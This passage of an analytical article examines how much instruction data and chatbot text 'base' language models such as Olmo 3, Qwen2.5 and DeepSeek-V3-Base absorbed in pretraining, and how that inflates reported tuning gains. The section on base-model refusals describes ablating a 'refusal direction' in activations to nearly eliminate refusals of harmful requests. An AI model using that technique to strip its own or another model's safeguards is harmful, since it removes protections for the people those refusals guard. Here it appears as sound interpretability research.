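4. They score every page in the crawl and keep the ones that most resemble the good examples.

The filter therefore selects web pages partly for their resemblance to an AI assistant's answers. Developers have a reason to use it, because *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the filter, tested several other quality filters and found none as effective.

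Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of their corpus, differently. They had a chat model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier on the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. The criteria for a score of 4 include a clear and consistent style, and the rating prompt mentions exercises with solutions, so a chatbot's explanation of fractions would probably score well. But the filter removes a lot of text about business, travel and entertainment, and AI-generated text is far more common on .com sites than on .edu ones. The filter could easily lower the total amount of AI-generated text while raising the proportion of it that reads like a tutor's answers.

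A direct test would be to hide chatbot transcripts in a sample of web pages and check how highly each filter ranks them. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes a similar test that used benchmark questions instead. Its developers ran four filters, including the one trained on OpenHermes, over a large web corpus that contained such questions. The filters that made training more efficient also tended to rank the questions higher. This supports the general idea that a filter favours text in the same form as the good examples it was trained on. It isn't evidence that filters favour chatbot answers over equally tidy human ones, or that they raised the amount of leaked text in any particular model.

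Choosing pages from well-connected sites might have kept out some leaked chatbot text by accident. Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites in the web's link network, compared with 27.5% for the least central. But when the DataComp-LM team selected pages by site centrality, the resulting models were no better than those trained on randomly selected pages, so developers have little reason to do it. DeepSeek has not disclosed which filter it used for V3-Base.

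### Refusals from base models

Refusals are a natural place to look for the effects of leakage, since people rarely begin replies to each other with "As an AI". In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to a chat model tuned from each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

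The three models got different prompts. Qwen 1.5 0.5B got the chat template of its tuned version, which it handled without trouble. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its own template, so the team changed the speaker labels slightly. For LLaMA 1 7B, the team used plain "user" and "assistant" labels and left out the usual description of a helpful and polite assistant, because that description might have given the model too much of a hint.

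LLaMA served as a test of the leakage explanation because its web pages predate ChatGPT. It refused about half of the requests. The average for all three models was 48%, so the two newer ones can't have refused much more often than LLaMA on average. The comments on the post also include a result for Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a dataset from 2020. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt contained only speaker labels. When the prompt also described a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often with a reply that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

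So base models can learn to refuse without leaked ChatGPT answers. Human writing contains many refusals, from customer service replies to dialogue in novels, and the word "assistant" may be enough to make a model produce them. One commenter suggested that a base model would write a "henchman" with far fewer scruples. The prompt matters a great deal, since Llama-2-70b scored close to the minimum for safety in Lin and colleagues' tests when it was given only a bare template.

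The evidence for leakage lies in how the models refuse. The newer base models often sounded like chat models, while LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt. Kissane and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activations. They computed a "refusal direction",

$$d = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations that a request produces at some point in the network. Removing the component along $d$ from every activation almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, and the direction worked even when it came from the chat version. Tuning had apparently strengthened a mechanism that was already there. In the LLaMA base model, removing the direction did not stop the refusals. Adding it did produce more of them, but many were of the kind where the model says it doesn't understand.

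We would expect this pattern if Qwen and Gemma had learned the chatbot style of refusal from the web, but it has other possible explanations. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 7B is an older, weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request. Commenters added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen 2's developers had deliberately included instruction data. Qwen 1.5 may well have had some too. Leaked text is therefore only one of several differences between these models and LLaMA, and three models are too few to separate their effects. If DeepSeek added no synthetic data, as it says, V3-Base would make a cleaner comparison, but it came out three months after the post.

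### The unknown amount and its effect

Even a tiny share of chatbot answers in the pretraining data could amount to a lot of training. If they made up 0.1% of V3-Base's pretraining tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 15 billion tokens, or some 20,000 times the size of LIMA's tuning set. We can't get the real share from estimates of AI-generated text on the web, because they count pages rather than tokens and include generated articles that answer no request. Those estimates are also least reliable outside English, where Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI-generated text in tests, and V3-Base was trained largely on Chinese as well as English.

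Knowing how much chatbot text was in the training data would not establish whether it caused any particular behaviour, such as R1-Zero's rechecking or a polite refusal. A second pretraining run without that text would help, but finding all of it is hard. At the threshold Visokay and colleagues used, deleting every page that Open Pangram flags would miss more than a quarter of the fully generated English pages and remove 4.5% of the human ones. Keeping only pages crawled before November 2022 would be more thorough, but the new model would also lack two years of human writing, which might explain any difference in its behaviour. Outside researchers can't try either method on V3-Base's own data because DeepSeek has not published it.

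## Olmo 3: instruction data in the last part of pretraining

Olmo 3 is much easier to assess than V3-Base. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the data for every stage of training along with the two base models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 deliberately put instruction data into the last part of pretraining, and *Olmo 3* lists every source with its token count.

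The first stage of pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from scientific PDFs and code. Ai2 left out what it calls "task" data, such as question-and-answer pairs and chats. There was too little of it to make a difference among trillions of tokens, and it affects benchmark scores so strongly that it could have skewed Ai2's tests of its other sources. Some web pages date from as late as December 2024, so this stage may well contain leaked assistant text. Ai2 added the planned instruction data in the second stage, a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens.

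### What is in the midtraining mix

Grouped by type, Ai2's 24 midtraining sources add up as follows:

| Type of data | Share of tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.5% | 25 million |
| Code | 20.0% | 28 million |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | 35 million |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% | 128 million |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | 3.3 million |
| Flan | 5.0% | 14.8 million |
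| Tülu 3 tuning data | 1.1% | 1.45 million |

The last four rows count as instruction data and together make up 28.3% of the mix, almost as much as the web pages and PDFs. The true share is probably higher, since much of the synthetic mathematics consists of problems with solutions.

The Tülu 3 data stands out most because Ai2 had put it together to turn an earlier base model into an assistant. The midtraining version also includes examples that Ai2 had filtered out of the final tuning set. Ai2 says it included this data, along with the academic tasks in Flan, "to prime models for instruction-tuning".

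Language models wrote the three question-and-answer sets. GPT-4o mini made the first by turning Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote the second, which has reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Ai2 took the third, also synthetic, from Nemotron-CC, an existing web corpus.

The reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering, come from nine datasets. Ai2 had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write some of them to teach seven abilities, including self-evaluation and backtracking. One task is to make a mistake in a mathematics problem and then recover from it, which is very close to the rechecking that DeepSeek described as R1-Zero's self-evolution. Ai2 also built Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, and it gives that model as one reason for including the traces. If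 Olmo 3 RL-Zero stops to correct itself, it may simply be doing more of what it learned in midtraining.

The Tülu 3 part of Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 1.45 million documents, 1,450 times the number of examples in LIMA. The ratio is about the same in tokens, at 1.1 billion to roughly 750,000. Anyone who tunes Olmo 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples is therefore starting with a model that has already trained on more than a million exchanges. The Tülu 3 part also has more documents than the 939,104 prompts Ai2 used to instruction-tune the 7B version of its previous model, OLMo 2 (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*).

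After midtraining, Ai2 trained the models to handle long documents in a third stage, using 50 billion more tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. It drew 66% of these tokens from the midtraining mix. If the sampling was even, the 7B model trained on about 9 billion more tokens from the last four rows of the table. Some of the long documents also contained exercises that OLMo 2 Instruct had written, such as quizzes, flashcards and dialogues between a professor and a student. Ai2 released the models from this third stage as the "base" models.

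### Why late data may count for more than its share

The 28 billion tokens of instruction data in midtraining are less than 0.5% of everything Olmo 3 7B trained on. They probably influence the model more than that share suggests, because they come late in pretraining.

AdamW, the standard training algorithm, shrinks the weights slightly at every step and then adds an update computed from the current batch of text. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, build on the fact that this makes the final weights a weighted average of all the updates. With learning rate $\eta_i$ at step $i$, weight decay $\lambda$ and $T$ steps in total, the update from step $i$ counts with weight

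$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda).$$

The product makes early updates fade, because every later step shrinks them a little more. The factor $\eta_i$ limits the very last updates, because the learning rate is then close to zero. Late updates made while the learning rate is still fairly high therefore count most.

Olmo 3's midtraining fits this description well. For the 7B model, Ai2 first raised the learning rate to $2.07 \times 10^{-4}$, about seven times its value at the end of the first stage, and then lowered it linearly to zero over roughly 47,700 steps. Suppose that Ai2 kept the weight decay of 0.1 that Walsh and colleagues give for OLMo 2. The midtraining updates then have a combined weight of

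$$1 - \prod_{j} (1 - \eta_j \lambda) \approx 1 - e^{-0.1 \,\times\, 47{,}700 \,\times\, 1.04 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 0.39,$$

where the product runs over the midtraining steps and $1.04 \times 10^{-4}$ is their average learning rate. On this estimate, 1.7% of the tokens account for 39% of the average at the end of midtraining. This doesn't mean that 39% of the model's *behaviour* comes from midtraining, since late updates start from what the earlier ones have already taught the model. But it does show why a share of tokens is a poor guide to influence.

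Bergsma and colleagues tested the effect of placement directly. They trained models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, a tenth of which came from a mix with more code. For each of several learning-rate schedules they trained ten models, each with the code-heavy tenth in a different position. They also measured how well a finished model predicted each batch it had trained on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\, \theta_T),$$

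where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ are the final weights. The best place for the code-heavy text was where this loss was lowest. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the low point came late in training but slightly before the end. When it dropped abruptly to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the best place was *before* the drop. Developers who save their best data for the last few steps may therefore be wasting some of it. Bergsma and colleagues think this explains why practice on GSM8K's training problems at the end of pretraining did not help Llama 3 405B on GSM8K.

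*Octen-WebGR* (2026) found much the same with a model that learns to retrieve 200 million web pages. The model retained a page best if it saw it late in training, while the learning rate was still high enough for the model to learn it. Weight decay was zero, so the forgetting can't come from the shrinking in the formula above. Later updates must have interfered with what the model had learned.

Neither experiment used conversations. An OLMo 2 experiment used data closer to instruction data, but did not compare early and late placement. Walsh and colleagues took a 7B model that had finished its first stage of about 4 trillion tokens and trained it briefly on a mix of web text and about 200 million tokens of mathematics, including GSM8K's training problems. Its score on 200 GSM8K test questions rose from 28.5% to 63.5%. When the same mathematics was mixed with much more web text, the score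 still reached 61.0%. The mathematics amounted to about 0.005% of the number of first-stage tokens.

### Testing one dataset at a time

Because the data is public, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) could build the tool described in *OLMOTRACE*, which finds passages in OLMo models' answers that also appear word for word in the models' training data. In one case, it traced a line of a competition-mathematics solution to the tuning data. They warn against treating such a match as evidence that the matching document caused the answer. Measuring the effect of data still requires training models with and without it.

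Ai2 does this cheaply with what it calls a *microanneal*, a short imitation of midtraining. The method dates from OLMo 2, where 19 of these runs took 130 billion tokens in total. The standard version for Olmo 3 works as follows:

1. Take 5 billion tokens from the dataset in question.
2. Mix them with 5 billion tokens of web text.
3. Continue training a pretrained checkpoint on this mix while lowering the learning rate.
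4. Do the same with 10 billion tokens of web text alone, and compare the two models' scores.

The last step is necessary because lowering the learning rate alone improves a model. When Walsh and colleagues continued training OLMo 2 on more of its ordinary pretraining data while lowering the learning rate, its average on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0. Ai2 did not always include this control, and it reports the gains from its mathematics datasets relative to the checkpoint before the run.

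The gains closely follow the form of the data. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. Two new sets of reasoning traces raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and the programming test HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Because the Reddit questions have the same multiple-choice form as MMLU, a microanneal can't show whether the model learned new facts from them or just got practice with the form.

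These scores are also weak evidence of whether the model would answer an ordinary request. To test that, Ai2 ran checkpoints on a version of its chat tests with a plain "Question" and "Answer" prompt. It also quickly instruction-tuned the models from its full-length trial runs and evaluated the results. But it based most of its decisions on the standard benchmarks, because it attributed most of the disagreements between the two kinds of test to noise.

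### Removing the instruction data and the traces

Ai2 also ran a full-length comparison. It trained one model on 100 billion tokens of a candidate midtraining mix, and another on 100 billion tokens of the same mix with the instruction data and reasoning traces removed.

| Tests | Full mix | Without instruction data and traces |
|---|---|---|
| Science multiple choice | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Other multiple choice | 75.7 | 74.0 |
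| Short written answers | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 48.7 | 43.1 |
| Code | 24.4 | 23.3 |
| Filling gaps in code | 31.9 | 29.2 |
| **Average** | **50.7** | **48.8** |

The full mix did better on every group of tests, and *Olmo 3* concludes that this sort of data helps even before any tuning. That seems right for the two kinds of data together, but Ai2 removed both at once, so the comparison can't show how much the instruction data contributed.

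The traces probably account for most of the gap in mathematics, which is by far the largest. They gave big gains in mathematics in the microanneals. Walsh and colleagues had earlier added instruction data *without* traces to a midtraining mix for OLMo 2 that already contained mathematics. This data, Flan and a selection of Stack Exchange answers, made up about 7% of the mix. The average on the multiple-choice tests stayed at 75.7, and MMLU rose from 62.3 to 63.1. The score on the 200 GSM8K questions fell from 52.0% to 46.5%, a difference of 11 questions that could easily be noise. On this evidence, a moderate amount of instruction data does rather little for a base model's benchmark scores.

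Test-set contamination complicates the comparison further. Ai2 found a lot of benchmark material in its midtraining sources, including some complete validation or test sets. Much of it was in Flan and the Nemotron questions. The comparison used a mix from two rounds before Ai2 began removing this material. If that mix included Flan, as the final one does, the "full" model may have been trained on some of the test questions.

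Contamination didn't always raise scores. All of GSM8K had leaked into the data, yet the model did better on it after Ai2 removed the leaked problems. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and Ai2 repeats their explanation that the leaked problems had a different format from the test. For the final mix, Ai2 removed data that matched any part of its benchmarks, including more than 60,000 training examples for DROP, a reading-comprehension test. But it kept 16 million other documents from Flan and Tülu 3.

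The comparison also doesn't test whether the instruction data prepares the model for tuning, which was Ai2's purpose in adding it. Ai2 gives a score after tuning for the full mix, an average of 35.3 on its chat-model tests, but none for the mix without the instruction data and traces. It also apparently left the synthetic questions and answers in both mixes, along with mathematics problems and their solutions. In the notation used earlier, both models come from $G$ plus a good deal of $I$, so the experiment doesn't show how a small tuning set would work on a model without $I$.

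### Blank lines instead of chat tokens

Before adding the Tülu 3 data, Ai2 had to choose a format for the conversations. One option was a chat template with special tokens. Ai2 ran microanneals with different formats and tested the resulting models on GSM8K and on CruxEval, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short programs.

| Layout of the conversations | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
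| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |
| Template with ordinary text in place of the special tokens | 46.02 | 29.65 |

The model scored zero mostly because special tokens in its answers interfered with the program that extracts the result, not because it had forgotten its arithmetic. The tokens were new to the model, and after training on them it kept writing them into its answers. The template itself did little harm, as the last row shows.

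Ai2 left special tokens for the tuning stage and also dropped the template. In the final mix, only a blank line separates messages, so a request and its answer look like two paragraphs of ordinary text.

This matters when testing whether a base model has trained on instruction data. An obvious test is whether the model can handle its chat template. If it does so fluently, as Qwen 1.5 did for Kissane and colleagues, it has probably seen the template before. But failure is little evidence that the model hasn't trained on instruction data. Gemma 2 failed to handle its own template in the same study, and a base model trained on Olmo 3's data might fail too, despite the 16 million instruction documents in that data. Searching for telltale phrases is also unreliable, because Ai2 removed reasoning traces in which a model openly refers to itself as a language model.

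The blank lines may also make it easier to accidentally trigger behavior the model learned from the instruction data. A user who types a question followed by a blank line reproduces the layout of that data without using a template. If the model then answered, it would seem to have learned to do so from ordinary text.

### How the practice spread

Other developers added instruction data at the end of pretraining before Olmo 3. Bergsma and colleagues cite MiniCPM, a family of small models from 2024, as an example. Ai2's own pretraining corpus Dolma 1.7, from the same year, included the instruction dataset Flan.

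Flan made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token midtraining mix for OLMo 2 7B. Another 2.5% came from Stack Exchange, where Walsh and colleagues kept only questions with an accepted answer and enough votes for both question and answer. Zhou and colleagues chose 400 examples for LIMA in much the same way, but OLMo 2's set has 2.48 million documents. For Olmo 3, Ai2 cut Flan's share of the mix by more than two thirds and added actual assistant conversations and reasoning traces.

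Ai2 publishes its data, so other developers can use it directly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters whose midtraining reuses Olmo 3's mix. The developers trained three versions, one on the original mix and two with extra science or reasoning data, and averaged their weights. All three versions were trained on the Tülu 3 conversations in Olmo 3's mix. Ai2 had kept such data out of Olmo 3's main pretraining run, but Instella-MoE's main run included Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a dataset in the style of instruction tuning. Instella-MoE's checkpoint from before midtraining has therefore also been trained on planned instruction data.

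That checkpoint already scored 70.9 on GSM8K, and midtraining raised this to 77.1. OLMo 2 7B had gone from 24.1 to 67.5. The earlier question-and-answer data may partly explain the smaller gain, but Instella-MoE's first stage also used more tokens and included several large mathematics datasets.

Developers have since found another reason to include instruction data. The mixes in *PRISM* (2026), a study of midtraining, contain some partly because earlier work had found that a small amount makes later reinforcement learning more stable. Poolside's midtraining, which comes after the base model, covers much of what people usually associate with instruction tuning. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, about 30% of the midtraining tokens, or 18 billion, are general chat. In the instruction tuning that follows, 85% of the tokens are records of coding agents at work.

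The most recent reports vary in how much they disclose. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on a fully open model for mathematics and web search, lists instruction data, questions and answers, and reasoning data in all three of its midtraining stages. The last two stages total about 420 billion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) divides its first midtraining mix by subject, with 45% for coding skills, 30% for science and mathematics, 15% for general knowledge, and 10% for older pretraining data. Its developers write that they wanted to teach "specific, often niche behaviors" and that they had other models solve tasks for the data. A good part of the mix must therefore pair tasks with solutions, but the breakdown by subject doesn't show how much.

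In *Trinity Large*, the announcement of a model with 400 billion parameters, the American developer Arcee AI writes, "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." It released two base versions of the model. Trinity-Large-Base was trained on all 17 trillion tokens, and TrueBase is a checkpoint from the same run after 10 trillion, which Arcee AI describes as having "no instruction data". TrueBase may still have been trained on a lot of model-written text, since the full dataset includes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

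The labels on the two versions are easy to misread. The model card for *Trinity-Large-Base* describes the checkpoint as "prior to any instruction tuning", which is true in the usual sense because no stage with that name had taken place. Only TrueBase has the stronger description. A researcher who chooses the full version based on its card could easily end up with a model that has already trained on instruction data.

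## Qwen2.5: base models that answer questions without being tuned to

Many well-known results on how little tuning a model needs come from experiments on Qwen2.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024 in seven sizes, with base and tuned versions of each. Most small-scale attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from the base versions, which are an odd baseline because they answer questions without being tuned to.

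### Counting answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, two Qwen2.5-Math models that Alibaba had pretrained further on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. The test had three steps:

1. Give the model the question and nothing else.
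2. Have GPT-4o-mini judge whether the output attempts to answer the question, however badly, or does something else, such as continuing the text.
3. Repeat this with two templates, and find out which prompt gets each model to answer most often.

The R1 template is the plain-text description of a conversation that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's special chat tokens and a system message with an instruction to reason step by step.

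The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered most often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, so Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

That label describes the model's behavior, not its data. DeepSeek says V3-Base trained on many OpenAI answers from the web, so a low answering rate is poor evidence that the pretraining data was free of assistant text. The 100% also needs careful interpretation, because competition problems on the web often come with solutions. This makes a solution a more natural continuation of a MATH question than a recipe is of a request about tiramisu. The gap between Qwen2.5 and the other models is more informative than the 100% itself, since all of them presumably trained on such pages.

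V3-Base also rechecked its own work when given the R1 template, writing "Aha! I can use this" in one solution and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in another. Liu and colleagues counted such passages only when a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini both identified them. The Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases like "double-check", while Llama often wrote "think again", and the team suspects that differences in pretraining data explain this. R1-Zero rechecked its work more often than V3-Base. But for nearly half of the questions the team examined, R1-Zero's answers with rechecking were no more accurate than those without.

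### How the prompt changes the score

The team then scored the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks, using four different prompts. The table gives the averages.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Researchers traditionally test base models with worked examples, because the examples show the model that an answer should come next. URIAL's three examples helped Llama-2-70b a great deal for that reason. The 7B Qwen2.5 model, however, scored about 60% higher without worked examples than with them.

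On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, the 7B model scored 69.0 with no template and 0.0 with the R1 template. Its weights were the same both times, so the zero must reflect how badly the model coped with the template, or how often the scoring program failed to find its answer, rather than an inability to solve the problems.

Liu and colleagues' suggested explanation is that Alibaba may have pretrained the models on questions and answers joined into a single text. A model trained this way would do best when an answer directly follows a question, because anything added around the question would make the text less like its training documents. If so, they write, the base models already resemble instruction-tuned ones when no template is added.

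### What Alibaba has disclosed

Alibaba began putting instruction data into pretraining well before Qwen2.5. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) write in *Qwen Technical Report* that they added it to the first Qwen models because earlier research had found that it improves performance on new tasks. They removed any instruction sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test sets they reported on.

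*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) says that Qwen2's pretraining data included "high-quality multi-task instruction data", partly to improve instruction following. It says previous Qwen models were trained similarly, so the small Qwen 1.5 base model that refused harmful requests in a chatbot's style was probably also deliberately trained on instruction data.

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) doesn't mention instruction data by name in its account of pretraining data, but it does say that the 18 trillion tokens included the data for Qwen2.5-Math and synthetic text from two tuned models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. Alibaba filtered the synthetic text with reward models, which are trained to score responses. The mathematics reward model takes a problem and a response as input, so at least some of the synthetic mathematics probably consisted of problems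 paired with responses.

The evidence for instruction data in pretraining is clearer for the mathematics models. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes using Qwen2-72B-Instruct to extract question-and-answer pairs from mathematical documents, clean them up, and write new ones. The resulting corpus had 700 billion tokens. It grew to over a trillion for Qwen2.5-Math, partly through more synthetic data from Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. Alibaba then continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base models on this larger corpus.

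Alibaba has disclosed that the Qwen2.5-Math base models were trained on question-and-answer pairs written by a tuned model. It has not disclosed what share of the tokens these pairs made up, or whether anything separated the question from the answer. Liu and colleagues inferred from the models' behaviour that the two were simply joined. Their guess is plausible, since that is the easiest way to turn a pair into text, and Ai2 used a format only slightly more elaborate for Olmo 3. The argument about baselines doesn't depend on the layout, because the pairs are instruction data with or without a marker between question and answer.

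Other developers prepare their mathematics data in a similar way. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes a corpus with synthetic question-and-answer pairs that include step-by-step reasoning.

### Joined text in a Llama model

Liu and colleagues also tried joined text on a model from another family. They took a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had extra pretraining on FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages, and trained it on problems joined with their solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning with the R1 template to the resulting model and the two earlier versions.

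| Model | Average before reinforcement learning | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With FineMath | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With FineMath and joined questions and answers | 0.14 | 20.7 |

Training on joined text brought the starting score down almost to zero, much as the R1 template did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same model ended up with the highest score. This fits the team's guess about Qwen. It also shows that a starting score can mislead, because a researcher who had only the last row would think reinforcement learning had turned a model that couldn't do mathematics into one that could.

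However, the team published no score for the joined-text model without a template, so we can't tell whether it had the ability all along. The joined data also contained new problems and solutions, so the model might have gained as much from the mathematics as from the layout.

### Gains that are partly recovery

A tuning study reports a score before and a score after. Let $t$ be the template used in the study and $t^*$ the best prompt that anyone has found for the base model. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

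$$A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{base}}(t) = \big[A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{base}}(t^*)\big] + \big[A_{\text{base}}(t^*) - A_{\text{base}}(t)\big].$$

The last bracket is recovery, the improvement a better prompt would have brought without training. In Liu and colleagues' run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen-Math template, reinforcement learning raised the average from 26.5 to 51.4, a gain of 24.9 points. Leaving out the template would have given 11.7 of those points without training, leaving 13.2. If the team had reported the R1 template's 0.0 as the starting score, the gain would have looked like 51.4 points, and 38.2 of them would have been recovery. These recovery figures are minimums, because someone may yet find a better prompt.

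The team also trained the 1.5B model with each of three prompts. The runs started at 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%, and given suitable training questions, all three ended at around 40%. Depending on the prompt, the same final ability would therefore count as a gain of about 32, 16 or 7 points.

With the Qwen-Math template, the best set of training questions was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school problems. Training on them nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests. Problems that easy can hardly have taught it competition mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Liu and colleagues write that the templates destroy an ability that reinforcement learning then reconstructs. The ability comes back as soon as one deletes the template, so "destroy" is too strong, but they are right that claims about large gains from pure reinforcement learning need more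 caution.

### The same training on other model families

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models. They used about 8,000 problems per model from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and rewarded only correct answers. The table shows average scores on mathematics tests for seven of the ten.

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
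| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B did better before training than the Llama, DeepSeek and smaller Mistral models did after it. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for behaviours such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. Both behaviours were almost absent from Mistral-Small-24B's answers at first and rose to around 50% with training. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, they were common from the start and hardly increased.

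Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's head start to its heavy use of synthetic data in pretraining, but they didn't test this explanation. Alibaba's disclosures are consistent with it. However, the Qwen2.5 models also trained on far more mathematics than most models, and model families differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of one kind of data.

The Mistral result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than recover performance lost to a bad prompt. After training, Mistral-Small-24B solved more problems on a single attempt than the base model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. But the result can't show that the checking arose without examples to imitate, because Mistral released the model in January 2025 and its web data could contain two years of chatbot answers.

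Zeng and colleagues gave simpler prompts to Llama, the smaller Mistral and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, because complicated prompts made these models' training unstable. That was sensible, but it also makes the starting scores harder to compare, because the models weren't all tested with the same prompts.

The team reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's GSM8K score from 65.5 to 90.2. But the base model scored 91.6 before that training in Alibaba's own evaluation, reported by Yang and colleagues, so the whole gain could be recovery of ability it already had. On the harder AIME 2024, however, training raised the score from 13.3 to 40.0, while none of the prompts that Liu and colleagues tried got the base model above about 20.

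### LIMO and s1

Two studies from early 2025 extended LIMA's argument from chat to reasoning, both starting from a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, tuned it on 817 mathematics problems with long, carefully checked solutions, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5 to 57.1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini, and the score rose from 26.7 to 50.0. It reached 56.7 with a method they call budget forcing, in which software replaces the token that would end the model's reasoning with the word "Wait".

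Both teams call the model they started from "our base model". It was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which isn't a base model by anyone's definition. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Alibaba had tuned the Instruct models on more than a million examples, including step-by-step solutions from the data for Qwen2.5-Math. It had then trained them with two stages of reinforcement learning, the second of which used the same method of comparing answers within a group that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. LIMO's 817 examples come to less than 0.1% of the number that the model had already been tuned on. If $P$ stands for all this earlier tuning, the two studies observed

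$$A(G + I + P,\; S).$$

Both teams nevertheless credit pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that pretraining included large amounts of reasoning data, so their examples merely activate an ability the model already has. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Ye and colleagues propose their own hypothesis, that a few well-made demonstrations are enough when pretraining has supplied the necessary knowledge.

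To support this claim, Ye and colleagues tuned an older model of the same architecture and size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored only 10.0 on AIME 2024, compared with LIMO's 57.1, and 60.4 on MATH500, compared with LIMO's 94.8. The gap shows that LIMO's score depends heavily on the starting model and not only on the 817 examples.

The team attributes the difference to better pretraining data. But both starting points are chat models that differed in tuning as well as pretraining. Alibaba writes that it expanded its tuning data for Qwen2.5 to fix weaknesses in areas such as mathematics. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of ordinary mathematical text in pretraining, question-and-answer pairs in pretraining, and the million tuning examples that came later.

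Alibaba had also released the untuned base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so either team could have started from that. Zeng and colleagues did, and before they trained it further, it averaged 4.5 on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts. Ye and colleagues reported 16.5 for the Instruct version, averaged over 16 attempts. The prompts may have differed, but the gap suggests that Alibaba's tuning had already raised the score a good deal.

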